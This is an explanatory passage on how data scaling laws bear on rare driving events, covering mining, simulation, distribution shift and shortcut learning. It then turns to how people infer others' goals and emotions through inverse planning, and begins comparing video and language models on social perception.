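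*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the Chinchilla model, describes the *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, as a sum of three parts. The first is a floor that no amount of data removes, because text is partly unpredictable. The second shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) give the original data exponent, which sets how fast the third part shrinks, as 0.285. They rebuilt the measurements from a published graph, found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and got 0.366 instead.

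An older paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), found an exponent of 0.095. Its formula has no floor, so it treats all the loss as removable. A curve that is levelling off towards a floor looks flatter unless you subtract the floor first, which probably explains at least part of the difference.

More recent work puts the figure in between. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to two large sets of training runs and got data exponents of 0.24 to 0.36. A formula in which model size and data interact predicted held-out runs better. In that formula, a very large model's removable loss falls with an exponent of about 0.15 to 0.20 as data grows. They warn that they cannot tell from their runs how much of the loss is permanent and how much would eventually disappear.

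| Source of the exponent | Data exponent | Extra data for a hundredfold cut in removable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's example | 0.1 | 10²⁰ times |
| Kaplan and colleagues (no floor) | 0.095 | 10²¹ times |
| Original Chinchilla fit | 0.285 | about 10⁷ times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues' refit | 0.366 | about 300,000 times |
| Videau and colleagues' interacting formula | 0.15 to 0.20 | 10¹⁰ to 10¹³ times |

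All of these estimates extrapolate far beyond any model that has been trained, and a language model's loss is not a rate of mistakes. Still, we should discard both the 10²⁰ figure and the apparent agreement between theory and evidence. In a companion essay, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that β = 1.25 gives an exponent of exactly 0.1, "the empirical ballpark", but their formula needs a β of about 2.3 to reproduce the original Chinchilla exponent. They don't measure β for driving, so we can't work out from the formula alone how much data a car needs.

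They also compare their slow rates with a classical rate in which error falls in proportion to 1/T, the faster of two textbook results. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) gives the classical exponent as 1/2, at which cutting error a hundredfold already takes 10,000 times as much data. Learning from examples has always needed more data than their comparison suggests, although the exponents in the table are still worse.

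### What happens with real driving data

More data does help driving models. For *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), Zheng, Yang and colleagues trained an end-to-end model on up to 4 million clips, or about 30,000 hours of human driving. The distance between the model's planned path and the human's path fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.188. Doubling the data therefore cut this error by about 12%, and halving the error would take about 40 times as much data.

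The researchers also ran the model in a simulator, where its own actions affected what happened next. Its navigation and efficiency scores rose steadily with more data. Safety improved quickly at first, but progress began to slow somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 clips. Zheng and colleagues suggest that small improvements in copying a path make little difference to safety in most scenes, and that further progress may depend more on which scenes the data contain. They used only 100 simulated scenes, so it is uncertain exactly when progress slowed.

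*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a larger study from Waymo, used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers to train 84 models of different sizes. As computing power, data and model size increased together, simulated failures fell along a power law towards a constant. A failure meant causing a collision or making much more or much less progress than the human driver, so driving too cautiously also counted. The researchers can't say whether the constant reflects real unpredictability in traffic or a flaw in the set-up, such as details lost between perception and prediction. The overall result doesn't show how the models did on the rarest scenes.

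Baniodeh and colleagues found that, for the same computing budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which leaves more of the budget for training examples. They suspect that driving models need the extra examples to learn the less common ways in which people drive.

The amount of information in each example matters too. A recorded steering action gives a model very little to check its predictions against. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) also trains the model to predict how the scene will develop, and finds that the model then gains more from additional data. This fits Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's diagnosis, because much of what the cameras will see next is predictable even if the driver's choice is random.

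### When rare cases have something in common

Both mathematical arguments leave out the possibility that a model can learn something about rare events from ordinary driving. Liu and Feng assume that the ordinary examples contribute nothing on average. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua go further and assume that the answer for each rare case is chosen at random, so learning one case doesn't help with the next and a network can only memorise. On a real road, however, a model that has learned to stop for a fallen cyclist should already have learned most of what it needs to stop for a fallen motorcyclist.

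Zheng and colleagues removed two of their 23 types of scene from the training data, steering around an obstacle at highway speed and queuing to turn. A model trained on 50,000 clips did much worse on these than on similar scenes it had trained on. With 2 million clips, none of them from the missing types, the gap nearly closed, and the model handled the highway obstacles even better than the comparison scenes. The researchers think it learned high-speed driving from some clips and steering around obstacles at low speed from others, and combined them.

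This is good evidence against the strongest form of the argument, because each missing scene had zero probability in training, and the formula implies that learning it would take infinite data. But both scenes were combinations of common skills, and the test compared the model's planned paths with recorded ones without letting it drive. A traffic break may not divide as neatly into skills the model has already learned, because the right response depends on knowing what the police are trying to do.

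Theory suggests that shared structure helps with some tasks more than others. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, built artificial data from a grammar whose few rules combine to produce many strings of symbols. Some rules were rare, with frequencies that followed Zipf's law. A network can learn a rule from one string and reuse it in another. When the task was to predict the next symbol, the rare rules no longer determined how fast the error fell in the long run. When the task was to classify a whole string, they still did, and the error fell with the same exponent as for Hutter's memorising program. In their analysis, this is because a network classifies a string correctly only if it has learned the rules behind every part of it, including the rare ones.

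Driving includes both kinds of task. Predicting where each nearby car will be one second from now is somewhat like predicting the next symbol. Deciding whether the person beside a stop sign is a pedestrian or a road worker is more like classifying the string, because a single detail can change the answer.

The structure a model needs may also come from knowledge gained outside driving, such as a driver's knowledge of how angry people behave or what a language model has learned from text.

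### Choosing what to train on

The arguments also assume that a model sees cases in the proportions in which they occur on the road. Engineers can change those proportions by searching a fleet's recordings for rare clips and training the model on them more often. If they raise a case from one in a million training examples to one in a thousand, the training required under the formula 1/(d p²) falls by a factor of a million.

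The fleet must still encounter the rare case, and the number of miles this takes grows as 1/p. Mining can therefore remove the penalty for noise but not for rarity. In the example with β = 1.25, the exponent would fall from 10 to 5 at best.

Zheng and colleagues also tried this, keeping the total at 2 million clips but including more of two types that the model handled badly. When they increased one type of highway merge from 643 clips to 2,569, the path error fell by about a quarter. When they increased one type of lane change from 4,972 to 21,836, it fell by a third. Under their general law, four times as much data should cut the error by about a quarter, so the rare clips improved the model at roughly the usual rate or slightly faster. But quadrupling the highway merges took only about 2,000 more clips, whereas quadrupling the whole dataset would have taken 6 million more.

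Engineers can mine data for rare cases only if they know what to look for. Liu and Feng admit that identifying the critical examples is hard, and in their 2022 version they explain that a model needs near misses as well as crashes, because it has to learn what successful avoidance looks like. They add that standard methods for rebalancing categories can handle imbalances of up to about a thousand to one, but in safety-critical driving the imbalance often exceeds a million to one.

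Mobileye addresses this with an AI agent called Meteor. According to the companion essay, Meteor proposes a description of a failure, such as a pedestrian whose legs are hidden. It then searches millions of hours of recordings for similar scenes, or generates them, and checks whether the driving model fails on those too. If so, the scenes go into the training data. The agent tries to find the worst *type* of scene while training reduces the average error within that type, which stops a single mislabelled picture from dominating. The design is sensible, but the essay reports no measurement of how much it improves a driving model. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also concede in the essay that existing methods, including mining, simulation and pretraining, already improve the signal-to-noise ratio. Their mathematics is therefore an argument against collecting data indiscriminately, which few developers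 still rely on.

Adam, a popular variant of SGD, does some reweighting automatically by rescaling the changes to each weight according to their recent size. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) found that plain gradient descent was slow to learn rare categories and that Adam did better. For a simple dataset, the paper proves that a related method, which uses only the sign of each gradient, is unaffected by how common a category is. The Chinchilla and Waymo models both used a version of Adam, so the plain SGD in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's proof doesn't describe them exactly. Adam may still not avoid the problem they describe, because rescaling enlarges the noise in a weight's changes along with the signal.

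### Making rare events in a simulator

Engineers can use a simulator to produce dangerous events instead of waiting for them to happen. *Importance sampling* is the standard way to do this without distorting the statistics. Suppose a car ahead brakes violently in one of every 100,000 encounters. Engineers could make the car brake violently in one of every ten simulated encounters, then count each of those as one ten-thousandth of an event. This weighting keeps the average correct, and the engineers get 10,000 times as many hard stops to study.

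It is difficult to choose which events to make more common. One car's braking is a single variable, but a dangerous scene can involve the speeds, positions and decisions of many road users over several seconds. Liu and Feng note that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which restricts most such methods to short, simple scenes.

Liu and Feng's own approach is to train the simulated traffic. Their group taught virtual cars to create challenges that rarely occur on real roads, then used them to test a real car on a track, which made testing thousands of times faster (University of Michigan, 2023). According to Mcity, the university's test centre, the training worked by removing moments unrelated to safety. This is a practical use of the filtered average, and it shows that filtering can work in a complicated setting. But the result was a faster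 test of a driving system, and finding a fault more quickly is easier than teaching a car to avoid it.

Simulation can help with training too, if the simulated scenes are good enough. *SimScale* (2025) found simulated data more useful when the other road users reacted to the car and when the example driver explored a wider range of manoeuvres. Planners that could represent several possible actions also tended to improve more as the data grew, perhaps partly because a situation can have several correct actions.

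*OpenLongTail* (2026) turned ordinary single-camera videos into synthetic multi-camera recordings and trained driving models on them. The models became more robust in rare events, but the gain depended on how closely the source videos matched the test events. Adding many poorly matched videos was an inefficient way to improve the models. Simulation can thus make a rare event common in the training data and still leave a distribution shift between the simulated event and the real one.

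### When the conditions change

A distribution shift can change which inputs a system receives, what those inputs imply, or both. Suppose a self-driving car trained in Arizona drives into a snowstorm in Minnesota. It will encounter stop signs half covered in snow, which it has hardly ever seen before. Only the inputs have changed, because the signs still mean "stop". In principle, a better model trained in Arizona could handle them, and a person who had never seen snow probably would.

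Now suppose the car goes to New York City. In most of the United States, a driver may turn right at a red light after stopping, but in New York City this is generally illegal. The red light and the street look familiar, but the correct action is different, and more recordings from Arizona would only make the car more certain of the wrong one. Gary Marcus's worry about a car trained among the relaxed drivers of Palo Alto is partly the same, because a gap that means "go ahead" there might not mean that in New York.

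Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues put both effects into one formula in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). Let A be the training distribution, B the distribution in use, and h the rule that a system has learned. Then

err_B(h) ≤ err_A(h) + ½ d(A, B) + λ.

The left side is the error rate in use. The first term on the right is the error rate under training conditions. The second term, ½ d(A, B), measures how different the inputs are, based on the rules that this type of model could learn. Any two such rules disagree at some rate under A and at some rate under B, and the term is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair of rules. If two rules agree on every clear stop sign but disagree on many snowy ones, the term is large, and the training data can't show which rule is right.

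The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors under A and B that any single rule could achieve. In the snowstorm, λ may be close to zero because one rule can recognise both clean and snowy signs. For the red lights, λ is large unless the system also knows which city it is in.

Collecting more data from A reduces only the first term. In Brian Ziebart's example of a detector on a rainy night, the error rises from 20% to 60%, so the other two terms must add up to at least 40 percentage points. Even if the detector made no errors in daytime, the formula wouldn't guarantee an error below 40% at night. The formula gives only an upper limit, though, and the actual error may be far lower. Engineers can use it to see when they have no guarantee of a low error, but not to predict a failure.

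Kaplan and colleagues trained language models on text from web pages and also tested them on books and Wikipedia. The loss was higher on the unfamiliar text by a roughly constant amount, however good the model was. Models that did better on web text also did better on the other text, so scale helped under changed conditions, but it didn't remove the gap.

### Shortcuts

A model can score well in training by relying on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer, which researchers call *shortcut learning*. The model that decides whether to stop by copying the cars around it has learned a shortcut, and so has one that recognises cows by the grass they stand on. Because a shortcut causes no errors under the training distribution, training does not correct it. The model fails when the cue no longer accompanies the right answer.

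*ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019) tested people and image-recognition networks on pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the one matching the shape about 96% of the time. A standard network did so only about 22% of the time, and usually called the cat an elephant. Texture and shape nearly always agree in ordinary photographs, so adding more of them does little to teach a network which one matters. When the researchers retrained the network on photographs repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless as a cue, it chose the shape about 81% of the time.

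Much larger models have since closed most of this gap. Dehghani and colleagues reported in 2023 that ViT-22B, a vision model with 22 billion weights, classified images by shape 87% of the time. *Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision* (Geirhos et al., 2021) compared 90 people with a range of models on 17 sets of altered images, including blurred, noisy and sketched ones. The best models, which had trained on very large datasets, were more accurate than people on most of the sets. However, the people saw each image for only a fifth of a second, and the models still tended to get different images wrong than people did.

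Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people and models everyday objects in odd positions, such as upside down or tilted towards the camera. People with enough time recognised them well. Most vision models did much worse, as did GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, but Google's Gemini 1.5 was about as robust as people. When the researchers cut the viewing time sharply, people did only as well as the weaker models. This suggests that people need more mental work to recognise objects in strange poses, and that by 2024 at least one large model could handle them in its own way.

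Models have more trouble when a familiar object is itself slightly wrong. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues edited pictures of well-known things, such as by giving an animal an extra leg or adding a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo. They asked leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count the legs or stripes. The models were right only about 17% of the time on average, mostly because they gave the usual number. All of them could recognise a dog, but giving the usual number of legs is also a shortcut that works for almost every picture of one, and training on more ordinary dogs would have strengthened that shortcut. Newer models may well be better at counting legs.

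## How do people work out what another person wants and will do next?

Drivers know from life outside the car that people have goals, that they seldom make an effort without a reason, and that someone who feels wronged may lash out. *Inverse planning* is a leading account of how people apply this knowledge to a stranger. A planner starts with a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. An observer can work backwards from the actions to the goal that would make them sensible.

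### Planning in reverse

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, express the idea with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

P(goal) is the *prior*, how likely the observer thought the goal was before seeing anything. P(actions | goal) is the *likelihood*, the probability that a person with that goal would act this way. The observer multiplies the two for every possible goal and scales the results so they add up to one. This gives the *posterior*, the observer's revised belief. Every term also depends on the surroundings, because a detour means something different when a wall is in the way.

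An observer could estimate the likelihood by remembering what people with that goal have done before, but memory is little help in an unfamiliar place. Baker and colleagues calculate it instead, by assuming that people are roughly rational and tend to choose actions that bring them what they want at little cost:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action),

where the value is the expected reward minus the expected cost. The number β sets how consistently the person picks the best action. If β is large they nearly always do, and if it is close to zero they act almost at random.

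Suppose a woman walks past one café and goes into another further down the street. If she had preferred the first café, she would have been unlikely to walk further, because the extra effort would have gained her nothing. An observer therefore concludes that she probably prefers the second.

To forecast what someone will do next, the observer works out what they would do under each goal and averages the answers, giving more weight to the more probable goals:

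P(next action | actions so far) = Σ P(next action | goal) × P(goal | actions so far).

### Mazes and food trucks

Baker and colleagues tested the idea by showing volunteers at MIT animated dots crossing a simple maze and describing the dots as intelligent aliens. In the first experiment, they paused each animation partway and asked 16 people which of three marked places the alien was heading for. In the second, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged where the alien had been heading at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw one or more complete routes and predicted which way the same alien would go from a new starting point.

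The table shows how closely four models matched people's average answers, measured as a correlation where 1 is a perfect match. The last model does no planning and assumes the alien is heading for whatever it just moved towards.

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
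| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The crude rule about the latest movement did almost as well as the best model in the first two experiments, because someone moving straight towards a thing is usually going there. The rule failed when the last few steps fitted two goals equally well. In some mazes, a gap in the wall offered a short cut to place B. When an alien walked round the wall instead, people rated place A nearly twice as likely as B, since an alien bound for B would have used the gap. The rule doesn't include the earlier detour, so it rated A and B about equally likely.

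The third experiment is the most relevant to rare situations, because people had to predict a route they had never seen. If an alien had repeatedly gone out of its way to pass through the same spot, people expected it to do so again, and only the model that allowed for a stop along the way predicted that expectation well. But no single model performed best in all three experiments, and the researchers decided beforehand which kinds of goal each model could consider. The results therefore support the idea that people reason backwards from plans more strongly than they support any particular list of the goals people consider.

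The maze models assume that the alien knows where everything is. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) dropped that assumption. In its main example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and round a building, finds a Lebanese truck on the other side, and goes back to the Korean one. People infer that his favourite is the Mexican truck, which isn't there, and that he had expected to find it behind the building.

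Sixteen people judged 73 scenes of this kind. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91 for what the student wanted and 0.78 for what he believed. A version in which he always knows where the trucks are scored 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. A version in which walking takes no effort scored 0.75 and 0.10. A rule that used only cues from his movement did about as well as the full model on beliefs, at 0.77, but scored only 0.62 on desires.

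In a second experiment, 176 people saw only a path and had to work out where three food carts were. The full model's correlation was again 0.91, against 0.61 for the movement rule. The researchers had to fit ten weights to people's answers for the movement rule in the first experiment, and 48 new ones in the second. The full model needed little change between experiments, as one would hope of a theory of how people cope with new scenes.

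The researchers left five of their original 78 scenes out of the analysis because the student's path in them fitted no rational purpose. The results therefore show little about how people interpret behaviour that makes no sense, including some of what people do when they are angry.

### From events to feelings to actions

The model also needs a part for emotions such as anger, which aren't goals. When something happens, a person evaluates it against what they wanted and expected, which psychologists call an *appraisal*. On this view, the appraisal leads to a feeling, and the feeling leads to an action. Observers seem to have a rough theory of this process, which researchers call a *lay theory* of emotion, and it can be useful even if it isn't accurate.

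Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015), in *Affective cognition*, used a gambling game to study how people infer someone's emotions from what happens to him. They showed 100 people a cartoon character who spun a wheel with three cash prizes, and asked how strongly he felt each of eight emotions. The researchers tested seven features of the result as predictors of these ratings and kept three: the amount he won, how far it was above or below the wheel's average payout, and the size of that difference regardless of direction. The last feature allows a disappointment to count for more than a pleasant surprise of the same size. People expected the character to be less happy with $60 from a wheel that usually pays more than from one that usually pays less.

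Another 122 people did the task in reverse. They saw the character's emotions but not where the wheel had stopped, and judged how likely each prize was. The researchers predicted these judgments by applying Bayes' rule to the first group's ratings, with the size of each sector of the wheel as the prior. The predictions correlated with the actual judgments at 0.81. This couldn't have been much higher, because the judgments of two halves of the second group correlated with each other at only about 0.90.

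In a third experiment, with 465 people, some trials showed the prize, some showed the character's face and some showed both. If e is the emotion, o the outcome and f the face, the rule for combining the two clues is

P(e | o, f) ∝ P(e | o) × P(e | f) / P(e).

The division keeps the observer from counting the prior twice. The model automatically gives more weight to a clue that fits only a narrow range of feelings than to a vague one. It correlated with people's answers at 0.81, compared with 0.73 for the face alone and 0.69 for the prize alone. So people combined the clues, as a driver might combine a short gap with a long horn blast.

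A gambler at a wheel makes no decisions that reveal his character, so *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) used a British game show in which two players each secretly choose to split a pot of money or steal it. If both split, they share the pot. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

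Their model first uses inverse planning to infer from a player's choice how much the player cares about money, fairness and reputation, and what they expected the other player to do. It then calculates four appraisals: how good the outcome was for the player, how it differed from what they expected, how things would have gone if they had chosen differently, and how things would have gone if the other player had. Finally, it converts these appraisals into 20 emotions, using weights learned from the predictions of 554 observers.

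The researchers tested the model against predictions that another 1,512 people made about 20 players, each with a photograph and a short description. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, the full model scored 0.85. A version without inverse planning scored 0.76, and a version that assumed players cared only about money scored 0.66. Observers expected a player who left with nothing to feel more envy after choosing to split than after choosing to steal. They also expected a software engineer to be more envious than a city councillor after the same betrayal, because they thought the engineer cared more about not being taken advantage of.

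The same appraisals apply to the angry driver. The driver wanted to get past and expected the lane to clear, and the car in front could have moved over but didn't. Each of these makes anger more likely, and an observer can work all of them out before the driver acts.

The last step is predicting what someone will do from how they feel. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2016), in *Emotions in lay explanations of behavior*, asked 100 people to complete sentences about what "Bob" did because he felt a certain way, with five answers for each emotion. For anger, 69 of the 500 answers had him hitting someone or something, most often a wall, and 56 had him yelling. Inferring the emotion from the action was much less certain, since Bob might have yelled because he was in pain. When another 100 people explained 15 of the most common actions across all the emotions, only about half of their explanations mentioned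 an emotion or an event likely to cause one. Under Bayes' rule, P(yells | angry) can be high even when P(angry | yells) is not.

### The angry driver in numbers

Several weak clues can add up, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a driver coming up from behind is angry, in a hurry, or neither. The table gives a prior for each state, the probability of each action in that state, and the resulting posterior.

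| State | Prior | Tailgates | Weaves | Holds down the horn | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 1% | 60% | 40% | 30% | 77% |
| In a hurry | 9% | 40% | 30% | 2% | 23% |
| Neither | 90% | 5% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

For the angry driver, the product of the prior and the three likelihoods is 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.00072. The other two products are about 0.00022 and 0.000001. Dividing each of the three products by their total gives the last column. The probability of anger rises from 1% to 7% after the tailgating, 18% after the weaving and 77% after the horn. The first two clues mostly rule out an ordinary driver, and the horn then makes anger more likely than hurry.

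The next step is to predict what the driver will do. Suppose the chance that the driver will cut in and brake hard is 20% if angry, 2% if in a hurry and 0.1% otherwise. For an unknown driver, the average over the priors is about 0.5%. After the three clues, it is 0.77 × 20% + 0.23 × 2%, or about 16%. The driver will probably still just overtake, but the dangerous move is now more than 30 times as likely, and letting the driver go by takes only a few seconds.

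The conclusion about anger depends heavily on the invented figures. If hurried drivers hold down the horn 10% of the time instead of 2%, the probability of anger falls from 77% to 40%. The probability of a dangerous manoeuvre changes less, from 16% to 9%, which is still about 20 times the starting figure. So an observer who is quite unsure of the driver's mood can still have a good reason to keep away.

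Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that the three actions are independent within each state. But a hurried driver stuck behind a slow car is more likely both to tailgate and to honk, so the second clue adds less than the calculation implies.

### Scenes nobody has met before

Ten yes-or-no clues can combine in 1,024 ways. A system that learned each combination separately would need examples of all of them, and most would be rare. The small model needs only 30 likelihoods, one for each clue in each of the three states, plus the priors. It gives an answer for every combination, including those nobody has seen.

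This saving doesn't require any understanding of minds, though, because a simple statistical classifier that treats each clue separately would save just as much. Inverse planning has a further advantage when an action isn't in the table at all. Suppose the driver throws a cup of coffee at the car in front. Most observers have never seen this happen, so they can't look up its likelihood. But they can work out that it points to anger, because throwing a cup doesn't help someone who only wants to get home sooner, but does help someone who wants to punish another driver.

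This reasoning has to include goals that concern other people. Braking hard in front of someone doesn't help a driver get anywhere, but it is rational if the driver wants to make that person's journey worse. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to such cases with a model that infers whether one agent is trying to help another or get in its way.

A change in the surroundings can also change what an action means. If the car in front has its boot open, a driver who comes up close behind and honks may be trying to warn the person in front. An observer can work this out without new examples of honking, just by considering that the driver may want to help. An early version of the maze model, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005), already had some of this flexibility. It both inferred an agent's goal and predicted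 what the agent would do when obstacles changed.

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman argued that people can learn new tasks from few examples because they already have intuitive theories of how objects move and why people act, so new examples only have to fill in the details. Kleiman-Weiner's *Précis for “Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence”* (2019) applies similar reasoning to morality. What people see and hear contains no explicitly moral information, so something in the mind must supply what is missing, and Kleiman-Weiner proposes that it is the ability to model other minds.

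### What infants expect

If these theories help people learn, they should appear early in life. Researchers usually test this by checking whether infants look longer at events that should surprise them. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, a review, describes an experiment in which an animated ball jumps over a barrier to reach another ball. By nine months, infants treat reaching the second ball as the first ball's goal, but only if the barrier makes the jump necessary. Liu and Spelke (2016) found that six-month-old infants already expect agents to avoid unnecessary effort.

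Infants can also infer how much an agent wants something from how hard it works to get it. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, showed infants an agent that worked harder to reach one goal than another. The infants then expected the agent to prefer the goal it had worked harder to reach. This held whether the agent had to clear a higher obstacle, cross a wider one or climb a steeper slope. The agent had approached both goals equally often, so a rule such as "agents like whatever they approach most often" can't explain the result.

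Infants also use danger to work out what an agent wants and will do. In *Dangerous Ground* (Liu, Pepe and colleagues, 2022), 104 infants aged 12 to 15 months watched an agent jump over trenches of different depths. The infants expected the agent to avoid the deeper trenches where it could, and to prefer the goal for which it had risked the deeper fall. The agent never fell, and its jumps were physically identical, so the infants must have been responding to what could have happened.

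Some of this research also suggests that infants track beliefs. In *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research*, infants watched cartoon rabbits open boxes that might contain a toy someone wanted. When the rabbits were wrong about which box held the toy, infants looked more at the rabbit who opened the box where it had started, as if they preferred the one that had meant well. But only 57% of their looking went to this rabbit, and 50% would mean no preference. Differences this small show up as averages over a group and are weak evidence of what any one infant understands.

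There are also simpler explanations. The psychologists who ran the ball experiment proposed that infants start with a theory containing only actions, goals and physical constraints, and add beliefs and desires later. Others attribute some apparent reasoning about beliefs to learned associations between agents, objects and places. The experiments on effort and danger fit the first proposal well, since they don't require an infant to think that an agent has a mind.

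### Built in or learned

The main reply to Lake and colleagues is that people only seem to learn from few examples, because they already have a lifetime of experience with other people. A 25-year-old who has spent six hours a day around others has roughly 55,000 hours of this experience. This is between the 30,000 hours of driving in Zheng and colleagues' largest training set and the 447,000 in Waymo's. By this measure, a new driver who recognises anger has had about as much data as some of these models, although hardly any of it was about driving.

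The comparison is crude, because an hour with other people isn't equivalent to an hour of recorded traffic. A child can test its guesses by grabbing a toy and seeing who objects, which a model trained on recordings can't do. The estimate is also much smaller for infants, since a six-month-old who has been awake for eight hours a day has had under 1,500 hours of experience of any kind. That is still a lot of examples, but the experiments used animated shapes and obstacles unlike anything at home, so whatever the infants had learned must have been abstract enough to apply to these unfamiliar scenes.

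In Medical Xpress' *Ten-month-old infants determine the value of a goal* (2017), Tomer Ullman, one of the researchers in the experiment on effort, says infants might begin with no understanding of goals and beliefs, a rudimentary understanding that they build on, or a full understanding.

Evidence from younger infants is mixed. *Teleological Reasoning in 4-Month-Old Infants* measured how much infants' pupils widened as they watched people feed each other sensibly or senselessly. Four-month-olds distinguished the two without training in the laboratory, and the researchers conclude that the infants already had general expectations that they could apply even to unfamiliar events. But Liu (2021) describes three-month-olds who have no experience of reaching for things and seem unsure whether other people's reaching is intentional. This suggests that infants learn part of the theory by acting,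 though it doesn't rule out a built-in readiness to learn it.

Baker and colleagues take a middle position, saying that the abilities in their food-truck experiments "need not be hard-wired" and have plenty of room to develop with experience. The argument about generalisation does not depend on the answer, because an adult with a theory of how people behave can apply it to a new scene wherever the theory came from. The answer matters more to engineers, because if infants can learn the theory from experience, a machine might too.

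### Where the inference goes wrong

A model can match people's judgments perfectly even if those judgments are wrong. Houlihan and colleagues say they tested only whether their model agreed with observers, not whether either was right about what players felt. In the maze experiments, the judgments could not be right or wrong because the aliens had no minds. High correlations therefore show that researchers can predict people's guesses.

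Emotions are hard to predict even with excellent information, far more than a motorist gets from looking in the mirror. Houlihan and colleagues cite an earlier study of 6,000 real events in which a classifier received people's ratings of 25 aspects of each event, such as whether it was expected and who caused it. The classifier did much better than random guessing among the 14 possible emotions, which would have been right about 7% of the time, but it still chose the emotion the person had reported for only 51% of the events.

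People also infer some mental states more easily than others. Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, found that in every condition people could work out what someone had wanted from their emotional reaction. How well they could work out what the person had believed depended on the evidence available.

People also make systematic mistakes, and tend to explain behaviour by a person's character when circumstances would explain it just as well. In a 1967 experiment, Edward Jones and Victor Harris asked American students to read essays for or against Fidel Castro and judge the writers' real opinions. Even when the students knew that the writers had been assigned a side, they thought that those who had written in favour of Castro liked him more than those who had written against him. On the road, someone making the same mistake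 would see a driver who is late for work as an aggressive person, since the lateness isn't visible from the next car.

*Hostile attribution* is the tendency to see ill will where the evidence is ambiguous. Kenneth Dodge showed in 1980 that boys with a reputation for aggression were more likely than other boys to retaliate when a peer spoiled their puzzle for no clear reason. When the peer's intention was obvious, the two groups reacted similarly. In Bayesian terms, the boys with aggressive reputations may have had too high a prior for hostility. If an observer in the invented example had a prior of 10% for anger instead of 1%, tailgating alone would raise the probability of anger to 44% instead of 7%. That observer would treat nearly half of all tailgaters as hostile, and might respond in ways that made some of them angry.

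Another weakness is the assumption that people act rationally. Baker and colleagues suggest that it works well for simple tasks like walking to get food, where people probably do plan efficiently, but that observers also apply it to decisions that people make badly. A driver who expects others to act sensibly may be too slow to allow for one who is drunk, confused or half asleep.

Even an alert professional can misjudge what a sober stranger will do. According to Google's report for the month its car hit the bus in 2016, the test driver had been watching the bus in the mirror and, like the software, expected it to slow down or stop.

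## Do vision models learn to understand people by watching them?

If people learn to interpret strangers from experience, a machine might learn to do the same by watching enough video. V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, learned from roughly a million hours of it, about 18 times the 55,000 hours that a 25-year-old has spent around other people. The video was unlabelled, and the model learned by predicting the embedding of hidden parts of a clip from the visible parts. Yet *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (Garcia and Isik, 2025) found that V-JEPA 2 matched people's judgments of which social scenes are alike less closely than a program that only read captions.

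### Three-second clips

An earlier study at Johns Hopkins University, where Garcia and Isik work, had already tested hundreds of models. *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) used 250 three-second clips of people doing everyday things together. At least ten people rated each clip on eight features, such as how large the scene was, whether the people in it faced each other, and how intense the action was.

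Vision models don't produce ratings like these, so the researchers ran every clip through each model, recorded the embeddings, and fitted a formula that predicts a clip's rating as a weighted sum of the numbers in its embedding. They fitted the formula on 200 clips and tested it on the other 50. A model's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual ratings. Because raters don't fully agree, even an ideal model would score somewhat below 1.

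The researchers tested 348 image models, 8 video models and about 25 language models. The language models couldn't process the clips, so the researchers gave them captions written by volunteers. The table shows the image model and the language model with the highest average scores.

| Feature | Image model (CLIP) | Language model with captions |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the scene | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Distance between the people | 0.66 | 0.66 |
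| Facing each other | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Acting on an object | 0.54 | 0.58 |
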